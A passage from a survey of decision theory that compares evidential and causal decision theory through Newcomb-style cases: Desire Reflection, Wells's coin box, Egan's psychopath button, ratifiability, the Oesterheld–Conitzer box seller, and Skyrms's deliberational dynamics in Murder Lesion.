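| Before she sees the boxes | 9 | 2 |
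| After seeing that A is empty | 0 | 1 |
| After seeing $10 in A | 10 | 11 |
| Average of the later values | 5 | 6 |

Changing the scales cannot repair the mismatch, because taking both ranks higher in every later state and lower now.

The cause lies in the conditional credences that EDT uses. Let a be an act, O an outcome, and E the possible pieces of evidence. Mary's present credence in O given a is

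Cr(O | a) = Σ<sub>E</sub> Cr(E | a) × Cr(O | a and E),

while the average of the conditional credences she expects to have after learning E is

Σ<sub>E</sub> Cr(E) × Cr(O | a and E).

The two sums use different weights. They agree when the act gives no evidence about what she will learn, since Cr(E | a) then equals Cr(E). In Mary's case, taking A alone is strong evidence that she will see $10, and her present credence in finding $10 given that she takes A alone is 0.9. After she looks, that conditional credence will be 1 or 0, and its average is 0.1 + 0.8q. The average differs from 0.9 because conditioning preserves the average of her unconditional credences but not of her conditional ones.

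### Why causal decision theory passes

In the causal formula, Mary's act and the causal situation (here, the contents of box A) together determine the outcome, so evidence can change only her credences in the situations. Since the average of her later credences in each situation equals her present credence, the average later value of each act equals its present value. If Mary uses this formula, she wants both boxes both before and after she looks.

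This works only if the situations are described in enough detail. If the agent lumps every possibility into a single situation, the causal formula becomes the evidential one and fails in the same way. If the world is indeterministic, even a full description of the present may not settle the outcome of an act. Arntzenius shows that it is then enough for each situation and act together to fix the chances of the outcomes, provided that the agent sets its credences by those chances and the evidence concerns the world before the act.

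Detail alone does not guarantee good choices. Suppose Harry must bet on a baseball game between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and he thinks the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If Harry divides the possibilities into "the Yankees win" and "the Red Sox win", the Yankees bet is worth $0.70 and the Red Sox bet −$0.70. But if he divides them into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", each act still has a definite outcome in each situation, and the Red Sox bet is better in both because it wins $2 rather than $1 or loses $1 rather than $2. Choosing that way, he would satisfy Desire Reflection but lose an average of 70 cents a game. Arntzenius's remedy is to choose situations that the agent does not expect to be correlated with their acts, wherever this does not violate the weak principle. It would violate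 the principle in Newcomb's problem, so there Arntzenius keeps the contents of the box as the situations despite the correlation.

### Whether the later wish counts as regret

An evidentialist may object that the test case depends on Mary forgetting her choice, and forgetting is a familiar reason to distrust later judgements. Arntzenius replies that the case does not need forgetting. Mary could be equally unsure of her choice before and after she sees the boxes. Or she could share a bank account with Rosie, who makes the choice, and have preferences about what Rosie does. Mary does have to be unsure which act occurred, because otherwise one of her credences would be conditional on something she is certain is false. But that uncertainty is not a defect in her reasoning, so the objection fails.

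Wolfgang Schwarz makes a better one in a 2008 blog post, *Desire Reflection*. He observes that van Fraassen's principle for belief does entail a principle for desire, but one with a different form:

Des<sub>1</sub>(X | Des<sub>2</sub>(X) = r) = r.

In words, the desirability of X, on the supposition that you will later assign it r, is already r. Mary satisfies this because she will assign taking both boxes a desirability of 11 exactly when box A holds $10, and she already assigns 11 to taking both with $10 in box A. We must average these conditional desirabilities using credences conditional on the act, as in the first of the two sums above. Arntzenius's equation would follow if we could use present credences as the weights instead.

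Schwarz also argues that violating the averaged form can be harmless, and gives the example of a lottery with no predictor. A ticket costs $1 and gives a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, someone without a ticket also has a 0.01% chance of winning. Buying is worth $499 and not buying about 10 cents, so one should buy. Suppose the player later forgets whether she bought a ticket and then learns whether she won. Whatever the result, she will hope that she didn't buy, because given that result she is $1 better off without the ticket. She can foresee that she will hope this, but it gives her no reason not to buy.

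The lottery shows that later desirability, as EDT measures it, can reflect a hope about what one did rather than a judgment of whether one chose well. A causal agent who is confident that she bought the ticket would not share the hope, because her win suggests that the ticket was a winner, not that she would have won without it. Arntzenius can also distinguish the lottery from Mary's case. The lottery result depends on whether the agent buys, so no friend could know it beforehand and advise her, whereas someone could have looked into Mary's boxes. If Weak Desire Reflection covers only evidence that could arrive before the act, it does not apply to the lottery but still counts against EDT in Mary's case.

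An evidentialist can resist the argument from the friend. A friend who has seen the boxes will advise Mary to take both whatever he saw, so she learns nothing about box A from his advice. She should expect $2 if she follows it and $9 if she ignores it. She should clearly follow such advice when what the friend knows is independent of her choice. When it is not, the claim that she should follow it assumes that she should hold the contents of the box fixed, which evidentialists deny. Arntzenius's argument shows that EDT permits a foreseeable reversal, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who already accepts EDT that the later ranking is the one to follow.

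### Paying not to look

The reversal affects what Mary does if she sees the boxes before she chooses. She knows that if she looks, she will take both, so she expects $2 from looking. If she chooses without looking, she will take A alone and expects $9. She should therefore pay up to $7 to avoid free information. With the usual sums of $1,000 and $1 million, Wells's *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* puts this maximum at $799,000.

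Good's theorem does not apply here, because its proof requires each piece of evidence to have the same probability under every plan, and Mary is more likely to see an empty box if she plans to take both. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, argue that the theorem was never a platitude, though they do not discuss EDT. One of their counterexamples is a clock with a single hand, no markings and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position on either side. If the hand is at an odd position, a glance leaves one odd and two even possibilities. The observer then gives "even" a probability of 2/3, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if the position is even, and she will lose. If the hand is at an even position, she will bet on odd and lose in the same way, so she should prefer not to look.

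They defend a weaker principle, Conditionality, in place of Good's theorem. Under Conditionality, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to any question whenever she can do so for free. She may choose any pattern of dependence, including doing the same thing whatever the answer. Mary satisfies this principle. If she could program the computer to respond to the contents of box A, she would have it take A alone in either case, which is worth 9 to her. Looking for herself is worse because she would not follow that program after seeing the boxes.

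Her refusal to look is therefore sensible given what she would do afterwards. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) take a similar view in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. An EDT agent that pays $1 not to see the boxes is guarding against a later choice that it now considers worse, and it would rather commit to taking one box if it could. Isaacs and Levinstein think a different case better supports David Lewis's complaint that EDT agents irrationally manage the news.

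John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds they show him a light, which is red with probability 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and they erase his memory in between. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. He is certain he will decide the same way every time. John now sees a red light. By the thirder rule from the previous section, his credence in tails is 0.90 if he does not pay and about 0.87 if he does, because paying means that some red lights are rigged. If he dreads torture enough, EDT requires him to pay. Yet paying cannot affect the coin, and no later decision that matters to him depends on the light.

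Isaacs and Levinstein concede that their argument fails under double halving, which makes John's credence in tails about 0.84 whether he pays or not. But they also suggest giving the two rounds to twins who are sure to decide alike, so that nobody forgets anything. If John is equally likely to be in either round, ordinary conditioning gives 0.90 and 0.87 again, and double halving no longer helps him. Paying for better news and getting nothing else, as the agent does here, is a defect in EDT if anything is. In Mary's case, any defect lies in the reversal that makes avoiding information worthwhile, not in the avoidance itself.

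### Betting on baseball

Evidentialists often reply that their agents end up richer in Newcomb's problem, and that this counts against causal decision theory (CDT). Arntzenius answers with a case in which he thinks CDT agents do better.

Mary now bets repeatedly on baseball at Harry's stakes. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose. If she hears that she will lose, her expected value under EDT is −2 for the Yankees and −1 for the Red Sox. If she hears that she will win, it is 1 for the Yankees and 2 for the Red Sox. She therefore always backs the Red Sox and averages 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = −0.7 per bet. A CDT agent who keeps a credence of 0.9 in a Yankees win always backs the Yankees and averages 0.7 per bet.

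Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that it averages returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells, who also rejects Arntzenius's argument, explains what is wrong with the averages. Before the announcement, Mary expects the Yankees bet to do better, and EDT does not tell her to back the Red Sox. After it, she backs the Red Sox, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox do $1 better than those who back the Yankees. The average of −0.7 combines a choice made after the announcement with odds from before it.

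The CDT agent's gain is also doubtful, because it requires her to have no beliefs about which bet she will make, as Arntzenius acknowledges in a footnote. If she does have such beliefs and hears that she will lose, she can infer that the Yankees will win exactly when she bets on the Red Sox. She prefers the Yankees bet only if her credence in a Yankees win is above 2/3, which means her credence that she will bet on the Yankees must be below 1/3. So if she expects to follow CDT, she cannot also expect to bet on the Yankees every time. Her preference shifts with her beliefs about her own choice, a difficulty for CDT that the next section discusses. Both she and the EDT agent would pay a small fee before the series begins to silence the predictor. The baseball case therefore does not show that CDT agents get richer.

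### A box with a fair coin

Wells designed a better case. A distributor tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000 in a box. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which gets her nothing extra. After the distributor has filled the box, a predictor guesses whether she will pay and sets a light. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects her to take it for free, and off if it holds the invoice and he expects her to pay. Otherwise, he tosses a coin to set the light. She can look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

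The table gives the evidential value of each act, before any fee, for a predictor who is always right.

| | Take it for free | Pay $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Without seeing the light | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| Light on | 2,667 | 3,000 |
| Light off | −4,000 | −3,667 |

Before looking at the light, an EDT agent prefers to take the box for free, but after looking she prefers to pay, whether the light is on or off. The reason is again the unequal weights, since the light is on three quarters of the time for people who take the box for free and one quarter of the time for people who pay. She foresees that looking would lead her to waste $3,000, so she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and loses an average of $1,000. A CDT agent looks, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains an average of $1,000.

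In Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist can say that the predictor gave one-boxers a better set of options. The evidentialist can't say the same here, because a fair coin determines what is in the box for everyone. She could avoid the loss if she could bind herself to take the box for free, so one might blame the loss on her inability to do so. Wells replies that the causal decision theorist cannot bind herself either and still does better.

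In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Arif Ahmed responds that Wells has not presented any single decision problem in which his claim is true. Ahmed distinguishes four problems that could be drawn from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, takes the complaint to be that the two agents start with different evidence, since each knows which theory she will follow later. He replies that the same is true in Newcomb's problem, where the one-boxer expects a full box and the two-boxer an empty one, so if the difference makes the comparison unfair, it also undermines the original argument for EDT. He adds that a CDT agent who expected to become an EDT agent before the second choice would pay the fee too.

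Wells's case counts against EDT more because it shows dynamic inconsistency than because the EDT agent ends up with less money. Before she looks at the light, the EDT agent agrees with the CDT agent that the best plan is to look and then take the box for free. She pays $2,000 because she cannot trust herself to carry out the plan. By contrast, a CDT agent who leaves Newcomb's problem with $1 doesn't think, by her own causal standard, that she gave up anything she could have had.

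### Which comparison of wealth matters

Both sides have to decide which agents count as facing the same choice. In *Why ain'cha rich?*, Schwarz says that Ahmed groups agents by the information they have when they choose. One-boxers then do better in Newcomb's problem, and the baseball case does not count against EDT. Schwarz instead holds fixed everything outside the agent's control, including the contents of the box, so two-boxers do better by the value of the second box. He admits that neither grouping can be justified in a way that would persuade the other side, and concludes that arguments from wealth always beg the question. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow offers causal decision theorists a different link between choosing well and getting rich, which treats the wealth an agent creates in the long run, rather than the wealth it ends up with, as the sign of rationality.

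EDT agents, like CDT agents, can miss the larger payoff in Newcomb's problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent and the predictor puts $10 in box A only for people it predicts will leave the visible dollar in the other box. EDT and CDT agents will both find box A empty and take the dollar.

Weatherson's own example suggests that these comparisons measure something other than the quality of a choice. Chooser sees a fair coin land and publicly announces Up or Down. Demon, who has not seen the coin but predicts Chooser's strategy almost perfectly, then guesses how it landed. Up is the obvious choice after heads, given the payoffs. After tails, an EDT agent picks Down, expecting 44, while an agent following a causal theory proposed by Gallow picks Up, which is worth 34 on average if Demon expects it. Over both results, the EDT agent averages 42 and Gallow's agent averages 127. The gap arises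 when the coin lands heads. Because Gallow's agent says Up after either result, Demon can't infer the result from the announcement, and after heads the agent gets 400 whenever Demon guesses wrong.

If Weatherson replaces the 400 with any positive number below 60, the EDT agent ends up with more wealth on average, but both agents still make the same choices. The theories disagree only about what to do after tails, and the payoff he changed is no longer possible by then. Both theories are consequentialist in the dynamic sense, so payoffs that are no longer possible don't affect either agent's choice. Those payoffs do affect a comparison of average wealth, because it measures how well an agent would have done by adopting each theory before the coin landed.

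## Choices that undermine their own justification

In the baseball case, a CDT agent who heard that she would lose preferred the Yankees only while she thought she would probably back the Red Sox. In some problems, every act likewise looks worse the more confident the agent is that she will perform it. Allan Gibbard and William Harper discussed the best-known example, Death in Damascus, in 1978. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. The man can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will go to the city where he has predicted the man will be, and his predictions are almost always right.

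Let survival be worth 1 and dying 0, and let p be the man's credence that Death will be in Aleppo. Staying is worth p by the causal formula, and fleeing is worth 1 − p. Because p rises as he leans towards fleeing to Aleppo and falls as he leans towards staying, each option looks worse as he leans towards it. The two cities are equally bad by the evidential formula, so EDT permits either. In 2007 Andy Egan published cases with the same instability but unequal stakes, in which he thinks one act is plainly right and CDT recommends the other.

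### The psychopath button

In Arntzenius's version of Egan's main case, Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to be rid of them, but not if he would die too. Pressing is worth −100 to him if he is a psychopath and 10 if he is not, and refraining is worth 0 either way. His credence that he is a psychopath is only 0.01. But he thinks pressing such a button is what a psychopath would do, so his credence that he is one is 0.9 given that he presses and 0 given that he refrains.

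Pressing does not turn anyone into a psychopath, so CDT uses the unconditional credence:

CU(press) = 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9.

This is more than 0, so Johnny should press. EDT uses the conditional credence, which makes pressing worth 0.9 × (−100) + 0.1 × 10 = −89, so he should refrain.

Suppose Johnny follows CDT and becomes sure that he will press. His credence that he is a psychopath rises to 0.9, and the causal value of pressing is now also −89. (Arntzenius's paper prints −80, an arithmetic slip.) He therefore wishes he had decided to refrain. If he becomes sure that he will refrain, his credence falls to 0, pressing is worth 10, and he wishes he had decided to press.

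The initial value of 8.9 depends on something Johnny believes about himself. His credences are consistent only if he gives pressing a probability of 1/90, since 1/90 × 0.9 = 0.01. He values pressing so highly because he is almost certain that he will not do it. The figure is also the average of the two later values, weighted by his credence in each decision:

(1/90) × (−89) + (89/90) × 10 = 8.9.

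Johnny therefore satisfies Desire Reflection, the principle that Arntzenius used against EDT. But he still breaks the maxim that the principle was meant to capture, because he can foresee regretting whichever decision he makes. Arntzenius objects to this inevitable regret. He has no strong intuition about whether Johnny should press, and he can imagine a causal decision theorist insisting that pressing is merely evidence of being a psychopath.

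Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, reports Egan's claim that CDT gets such cases wrong because it requires the risky act, while most people are right to see refraining as the only rational choice. Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replies that if Newcomb's problem doesn't already refute CDT, then Egan's cases don't either. A person who takes both boxes has, after all, already agreed to ignore bad news that her act does not cause. But unlike Johnny, she does not want to change her mind once she has decided.

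### Ratifiable acts

An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that one has decided on it. To test an act A, the agent supposes that she has irrevocably decided on A, adjusts her credences in the causal situations K accordingly, and values every act X by the result:

CU(X | decide A) = Σ Cr(K | decide A) × U(X in K), summed over the situations K.

An option A is ratifiable if CU(A | decide A) ≥ CU(B | decide A) for every alternative B. The table applies this test to Johnny and Mary, who faced Newcomb's problem with $10 in box A and a 90% reliable predictor.

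| Decision | Value of that act once decided | Value of the alternative | Ratifiable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take both boxes | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Take box A alone | 9 | 10 | No |
| Press the button | −89 | 0 | No |
| Do not press | 0 | 10 | No |

When Mary decides to take both boxes, she learns disappointing news about box A, but the extra dollar is still worth taking. Johnny's decision to press, however, is evidence that he is a psychopath, for whom pressing is worth −100, and this removes his reason for pressing. If pressing were worth 1 to a psychopath instead, it would be better than refraining whether or not he was one. He could then decide to press, conclude that he was probably a psychopath, and go ahead without regret.

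An EDT agent has less trouble with the button. If he is sure that he will refrain, he can still think that he would probably be a psychopath if he pressed, so pressing remains worth −89 and he is content to refrain. According to Arntzenius, this holds only if the agent's credences conditional on pressing remain defined when he is certain that he will not press, and deliberation does not change them. Otherwise, even an EDT agent may regret a decision as soon as he has made it.

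*On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* argues that Egan judges CDT by a description of the case that is inconsistent with the one CDT uses. It concedes that CDT can recommend unratifiable acts, and treats this as a problem about intentions. Deciding on an act means forming an intention to perform it, and an agent who forms an intention to perform an unratifiable act immediately has reason to give it up.

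### The argument from regret

Whether that is a fault depends on how regret should affect choice. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, distinguishes two principles. The strong one holds that you cannot rationally choose an act if you know you will regret it once you have chosen it. The weak one forbids such an act only if there is some alternative you would not regret choosing. The strong principle gives the following argument against CDT.

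1. Johnny knows that if he decides to press, he will then judge refraining to be better.
2. That judgement will take account of evidence that he does not have now, namely his own decision.
3. It is irrational to choose an act when one knows that one will regret the choice in this way.
4. So it is irrational for Johnny to press.
5. CDT tells him to press, so CDT is mistaken.

But the same reasoning also rules out refraining. If he decides to refrain, he will conclude that he is not a psychopath and judge pressing to be better. The strong principle therefore leaves him with no rational choice, so Egan, who thinks that refraining is rational, has to reject it. The weak principle avoids this result only because it favors neither act when he would regret both. Egan's verdict needs other support, such as the strong intuition that pressing is foolish.

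Adding a coin toss does not necessarily help. Suppose Johnny can let a fair coin decide whether he presses, and choosing to toss it tells him nothing about whether he is a psychopath. His credence stays at 0.01, so tossing is worth 4.45 and pressing outright is worth 8.9, and he will regret the toss. Joyce points out that, in general, the value of a mixture of two acts lies between the values of the acts themselves, so the better act beats the mixture unless the two acts are tied. He adds that someone could penalise an agent for randomising.

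The weak principle does have consequences when one option is ratifiable, and these can be unattractive. In an example that Egan credits to Anil Gupta, a person can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or abstain. Cigar types would be slightly better off with cigarettes, cigarette types would be slightly better off with cigars, and both would be much worse off abstaining. Abstainers would be slightly worse off smoking either. Suppose that the best option for each type is worth 10, the second best 9, and abstaining 0 to a smoker of either type. Abstaining is the only ratifiable act. But someone with a strong urge to smoke might give probability 0.49 to each smoking type and 0.02 to being an abstainer. Smoking a cigar or a cigarette then has an expected value of 9.49, and abstaining 0.2. Joyce thinks it would be crazy for her to abstain merely because abstaining is ratifiable.

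He rejects both principles. In his view, foreseen regret matters only when it changes how good the act looks now. If an expert tells you that you will bitterly regret eating a certain pepper, you learn that it is probably far too hot, so eating it looks worse and you leave it alone. When every option brings regret, the regret an act will bring need not lower its value relative to the others. The causal value of pressing already includes Johnny's later dismay at −89, weighted by how likely he is to decide to press. Marking the act down again for being unratifiable would count the same consideration twice.

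Joyce also asks whether the regret would be warranted, that is, whether it would survive full knowledge of the relevant facts. Regret at pressing is warranted only if Johnny is a psychopath, and regret at refraining only if he is not. Johnny knows that he will regret whichever act he chooses, but he doesn't know whether that regret will be warranted. A defender of ratifiability may think it decisive that Johnny would take back either decision if he could. Joyce answers that if the decision is irrevocable, Johnny has to act on the evidence he has before he makes it, and if it is revocable, he will swing back and forth between the options without settling on one.

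This reply explains why regret alone cannot condemn an act, but it is a poor defence of pressing at once on the basis of the 8.9 figure. That figure depends on the assumption that Johnny will almost certainly refrain, so he can't rely on it while deciding to press. Joyce agrees, arguing that CDT, properly understood, requires an agent to consider what his own inclinations reveal before he acts. He also argues that in Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases, an agent who does this ends up indifferent. Schwarz likewise denies that a rational CDT agent could decide to press, because by the time he had decided, refraining would have the greater expected utility.

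Joyce's position still permits Johnny to press in the end, which many people find absurd. Joyce distrusts this intuition because psychologists have found that people give too much weight to the status quo and choose differently when the same options are described differently. Refraining looks like the status quo in Egan's cases, and Joyce suggests that people are less comfortable refraining when the risky act would prevent a loss instead of securing a gain. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't explain away the whole intuition. A person can object to pressing because nine in ten of those who press die, whichever outcome counts as the status quo.

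### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

An agent may tolerate regret more readily if he loses nothing by it. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) construct an unstable problem in which someone else has an incentive to exploit him. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the agent, as buyer, may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both think the prediction is 75% likely to be right, and the seller can predict any randomising the buyer is able to do.

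Whichever box he buys, it contains money only if her prediction was wrong. He can therefore expect to get 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 for his dollar, a loss of $0.25. EDT tells him to decline. Under CDT he has to use his credences before taking his own choice into account. Let p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and p<sub>0</sub> be his credences that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 and no purchase. Then

Cr(money in box 1) + Cr(money in box 2) = (p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>2</sub>) + (p<sub>0</sub> + p<sub>1</sub>) = 1 + p<sub>0</sub>.

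Since the sum is at least 1, at least one box contains the $3 with probability 0.5 or more. He expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

None of his three options is ratifiable. If he is sure he will buy box 1, he expects the money to be in box 2, and if he is sure he will decline, he expects both boxes to be full. The strong regret principle would therefore forbid all three options, including declining, and the weak one would forbid none of them.

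A causal decision theorist can object that the expected loss of $0.25 is calculated with the evidential formula. Oesterheld and Conitzer grant that the two theories disagree about what to expect, so they also look for a sure loss. They add a choice before the sale, because a buyer who foresaw a small fee for undoing his purchase would not buy a box in the first place. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer for $0.20.

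The buyer cannot commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he values going ahead at −$0.25 and pays the $0.20 instead. He loses money for certain, although he would have lost nothing by refusing on both days. He would pay even if he followed EDT on Monday, as long as he knew he would follow CDT on Tuesday. If it seems unfair that the seller knows more than he does, another person can make the prediction and fill the boxes without telling her what is in them.

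CDT agents also change their minds in Newcomb's problem. Before the predictor examines them, they would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards they take both. Causal decision theorists explain that a commitment can affect the boxes' contents only if it is made before the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that no prediction occurs between Monday and Tuesday. The buyer merely treats his present choice differently from his future one. Suppose that on Monday he thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box. He would then value placing an irrevocable order for box 1 that day at $0.50, and leaving the choice to himself on Tuesday at −$0.25.

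Trying to be unpredictable may not protect the buyer, because the seller needs to predict his choice only slightly better than chance. If she were right 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 instead of $3 in any box she fills. The buyer would still expect a profit of at least 5 cents, and she would expect to gain 5.5 cents from him. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that has won 61% more rounds than it has lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which suggests that people can be predictable even when they are trying not to be. If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can predict its choice exactly.

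Some buyers could do better by tossing a coin to choose a box. If the seller cannot predict how the coin lands, this is worth $0.50 on average and is ratifiable. But CDT never requires an agent to toss a coin, because one of the boxes is always at least as good as tossing. A seller who can see the buyer toss the coin can also empty both boxes when that happens. The buyer then has a causal reason not to randomise, and faces the original offer again.

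Oesterheld and Conitzer say less in reply to the objection that such contrived cases are irrelevant, like testing a car under water. They note that the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantage. They also discuss changes to CDT. A buyer who followed the policy he would have chosen on Monday would refuse to pay for the cancellation, but he would still buy a box when faced with the offer alone.

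He would do better to rank acts by their worst case over a set of priors, as in the urn problem. If one prior makes box 1 probably empty and another makes box 2 probably empty, each purchase has a negative worst case, so he declines both. On Monday he would foresee this and keep his 20 cents. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since doing so is better by the same amount under every prior. However, he would then face the difficulties with updating that arise for sets of priors.

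The sure loss is open to Hedden's objection that a sequence of acts is not an option. On Monday the buyer cannot choose to refuse on both days, because he does not control what he will do on Tuesday. The EDT agent in Wells's case made a similar payment to avoid seeing a light. The single offer is harder for causal decision theorists to dismiss. Unlike a person who takes both of Newcomb's boxes, the buyer usually does worse than he could have done with the boxes in front of him, because when the seller is right, he has paid for the empty box and the other one is full.

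### Rules for unstable choices

According to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends the theory, Egan's button has led philosophers to modify CDT in many ways or reject it. Some of them move towards EDT, and *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) counts Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden, who have written on self-frustrating decisions, among this group. *Egan and Agents* keeps the evidential formula but adds a test for cases in which it would mislead the agent. Under this test, an agent facing Newcomb's problem replaces her conditional credences with equal ones and then takes both boxes.

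Jack Spencer and Ian Wells defend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem but think that CDT fails when an agent has a safe option. In their main example, the Frustrater, the agent takes box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the predictor expected her to take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 in total, so at least one has a causal expected value of $50 or more. CDT therefore never recommends the envelope, even though agents who choose a box usually find it empty.

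Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, argues that this follows only if the agent is risk-neutral. Under the rule from Allais's problem that squares probabilities, for example, an even chance of $100 is worth 0.5² × 100 = 25, so an agent who thinks the money is equally likely to be in either box takes the envelope. Causal decision theorists can therefore either accept risk aversion and take the envelope, or call risk aversion irrational and also dismiss the intuition that favours the envelope.

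Risk aversion does not make the choice stable, however. Once the agent is sure that she will take the envelope, she expects $50 in each box, with no risk, and wishes she had chosen a box. Risk aversion also does not stop Johnny from wanting to press at first. With squared probabilities, he should stop wanting to press when his credence that he is a psychopath passes about 4.7%, instead of 9.1%, but he starts at 1%.

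Another approach compares how unratifiable the acts are. To choose between A and B, the agent works out how much better or worse A is than B, supposing that she has decided on A, and how much better or worse B is than A, supposing that she has decided on B. She then picks the act that compares more favorably. Pressing the button is worse than refraining by 89 if Johnny has decided to press, and refraining is worse than pressing by only 10 if he has decided to refrain, so he should refrain. Mary should still take both boxes, which is better by 1 on either supposition. J. Dmitri Gallow has defended a causal theory that compares two acts in this way, and Abelard Podgorski's tournament decision theory also ranks options by comparing them in pairs.

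In the Frustrater, the comparison favors the envelope, which is the answer Spencer and Wells want. If the predictor is perfect, a box is worse than the envelope by $40 once the agent has decided on the box, and the envelope is worse than a box by $10 once she has decided on the envelope. But with Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller, the comparison favors buying a box, even though a buyer is certain to lose her dollar if predictions are perfect. Buying is worse than declining by $1 once she has decided to buy, while declining is worse than buying by $2 once she has decided to decline, because both boxes are then full. Buying also brings more regret than declining, $3 rather than $2, because once she has decided on one box, she expects the other to hold the money and thinks she would be $3 better off buying that one.

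Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues more generally that no plausible theory whose advice stays the same while the agent makes up her mind can satisfy Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Roughly, the principle is that if you would prefer one act to another on learning that an event occurred, and also on learning that it did not, you should prefer it without knowing. The usual argument for taking both boxes applies this principle to the event that box A is full. A causal decision theorist who wants stable advice must therefore justify taking both boxes with a more limited principle.

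## Deliberating until beliefs stop changing

A causal decision theorist can let the agent follow the theory's changing advice until it stops changing, rather than look for advice that never changes. When Johnny, who can press the button that kills all psychopaths, sees that pressing looks best, he can become slightly more confident, rather than certain, that he will press it. He can then consider what this suggests about him and evaluate pressing again. Brian Skyrms developed a formal model of this reasoning in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), and Arntzenius and Joyce both use it in responding to Egan's cases.

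### Skyrms's model

The agent in the model has credences about her own acts as well as about the world. Joyce describes each round of her deliberation as having two steps.

1. She works out the causal expected utility of each act from her current credences. She then averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. This average, the status quo, is what she currently expects from the whole decision.
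2. She raises her credence in acts worth more than the status quo, lowers it in acts worth less, and revises her beliefs about the world to match.

She repeats the two steps until a round changes nothing, at which point she is in a deliberational equilibrium. The second step assumes that she thinks she is free to do whatever she judges best, so if an act looks better than average, she has a reason to expect that she will perform it.

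Many rules fit this description. One of them is

Cr<sub>new</sub>(A) = Cr(A) × U(A) / U(status quo),

with utilities measured on a scale whose lowest value is zero. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is always worth $1 more than taking box A alone, so Mary's credence that she will take both rises towards 1. The man in Damascus ends up undecided instead. If Death predicts perfectly and the man gives fleeing a credence of q, then fleeing is worth 1 − q and staying is worth q. The status quo is 2q(1 − q), and the rule sets his credence in fleeing to q(1 − q) / 2q(1 − q) = 1/2 in a single round, unless he was already certain what he would do.

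### Murder Lesion

Joyce's main example takes longer to settle. You have a gun aimed at the despot Alfred and care only about what is best for your country. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30 because he will take revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but makes their hands shake. 80% of people with the lesion shoot, and they always miss, while 10% of people without it shoot, and they always hit.

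Your credence that you will shoot is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.24, and shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2. Applying the sample rule starts with adding 30 to every utility, which makes shooting worth 32 and refraining worth 30. The status quo is then worth 0.24 × 32 + 0.76 × 30 = 30.48, and your credence in shooting rises to 0.24 × 32 / 30.48, or about 0.252.

Joyce leaves open exactly how your credence in the lesion should change in response. Suppose you hold fixed your credence in the lesion given each act, which is 2/3 if you shoot and 1/19 if you do not. If p is your credence in shooting, then

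Cr(lesion) = (2/3)p + (1/19)(1 − p),

and shooting is worth 10 − 40 × Cr(lesion) on the original scale.

| Rounds completed | Credence in shooting | Credence in the lesion | Value of shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.252 | 0.207 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0.263 | 0.214 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.308 | 0.242 | 0.34 |
| Limit | 0.321 | 0.250 | 0 |

The process ends when p is 9/28. Shooting and refraining are then both worth 0, so you have no reason to become more confident that you will do either. If you had started out more inclined to shoot, with p at 0.5, shooting would have been worth about −4.4 and p would have fallen towards 9/28.

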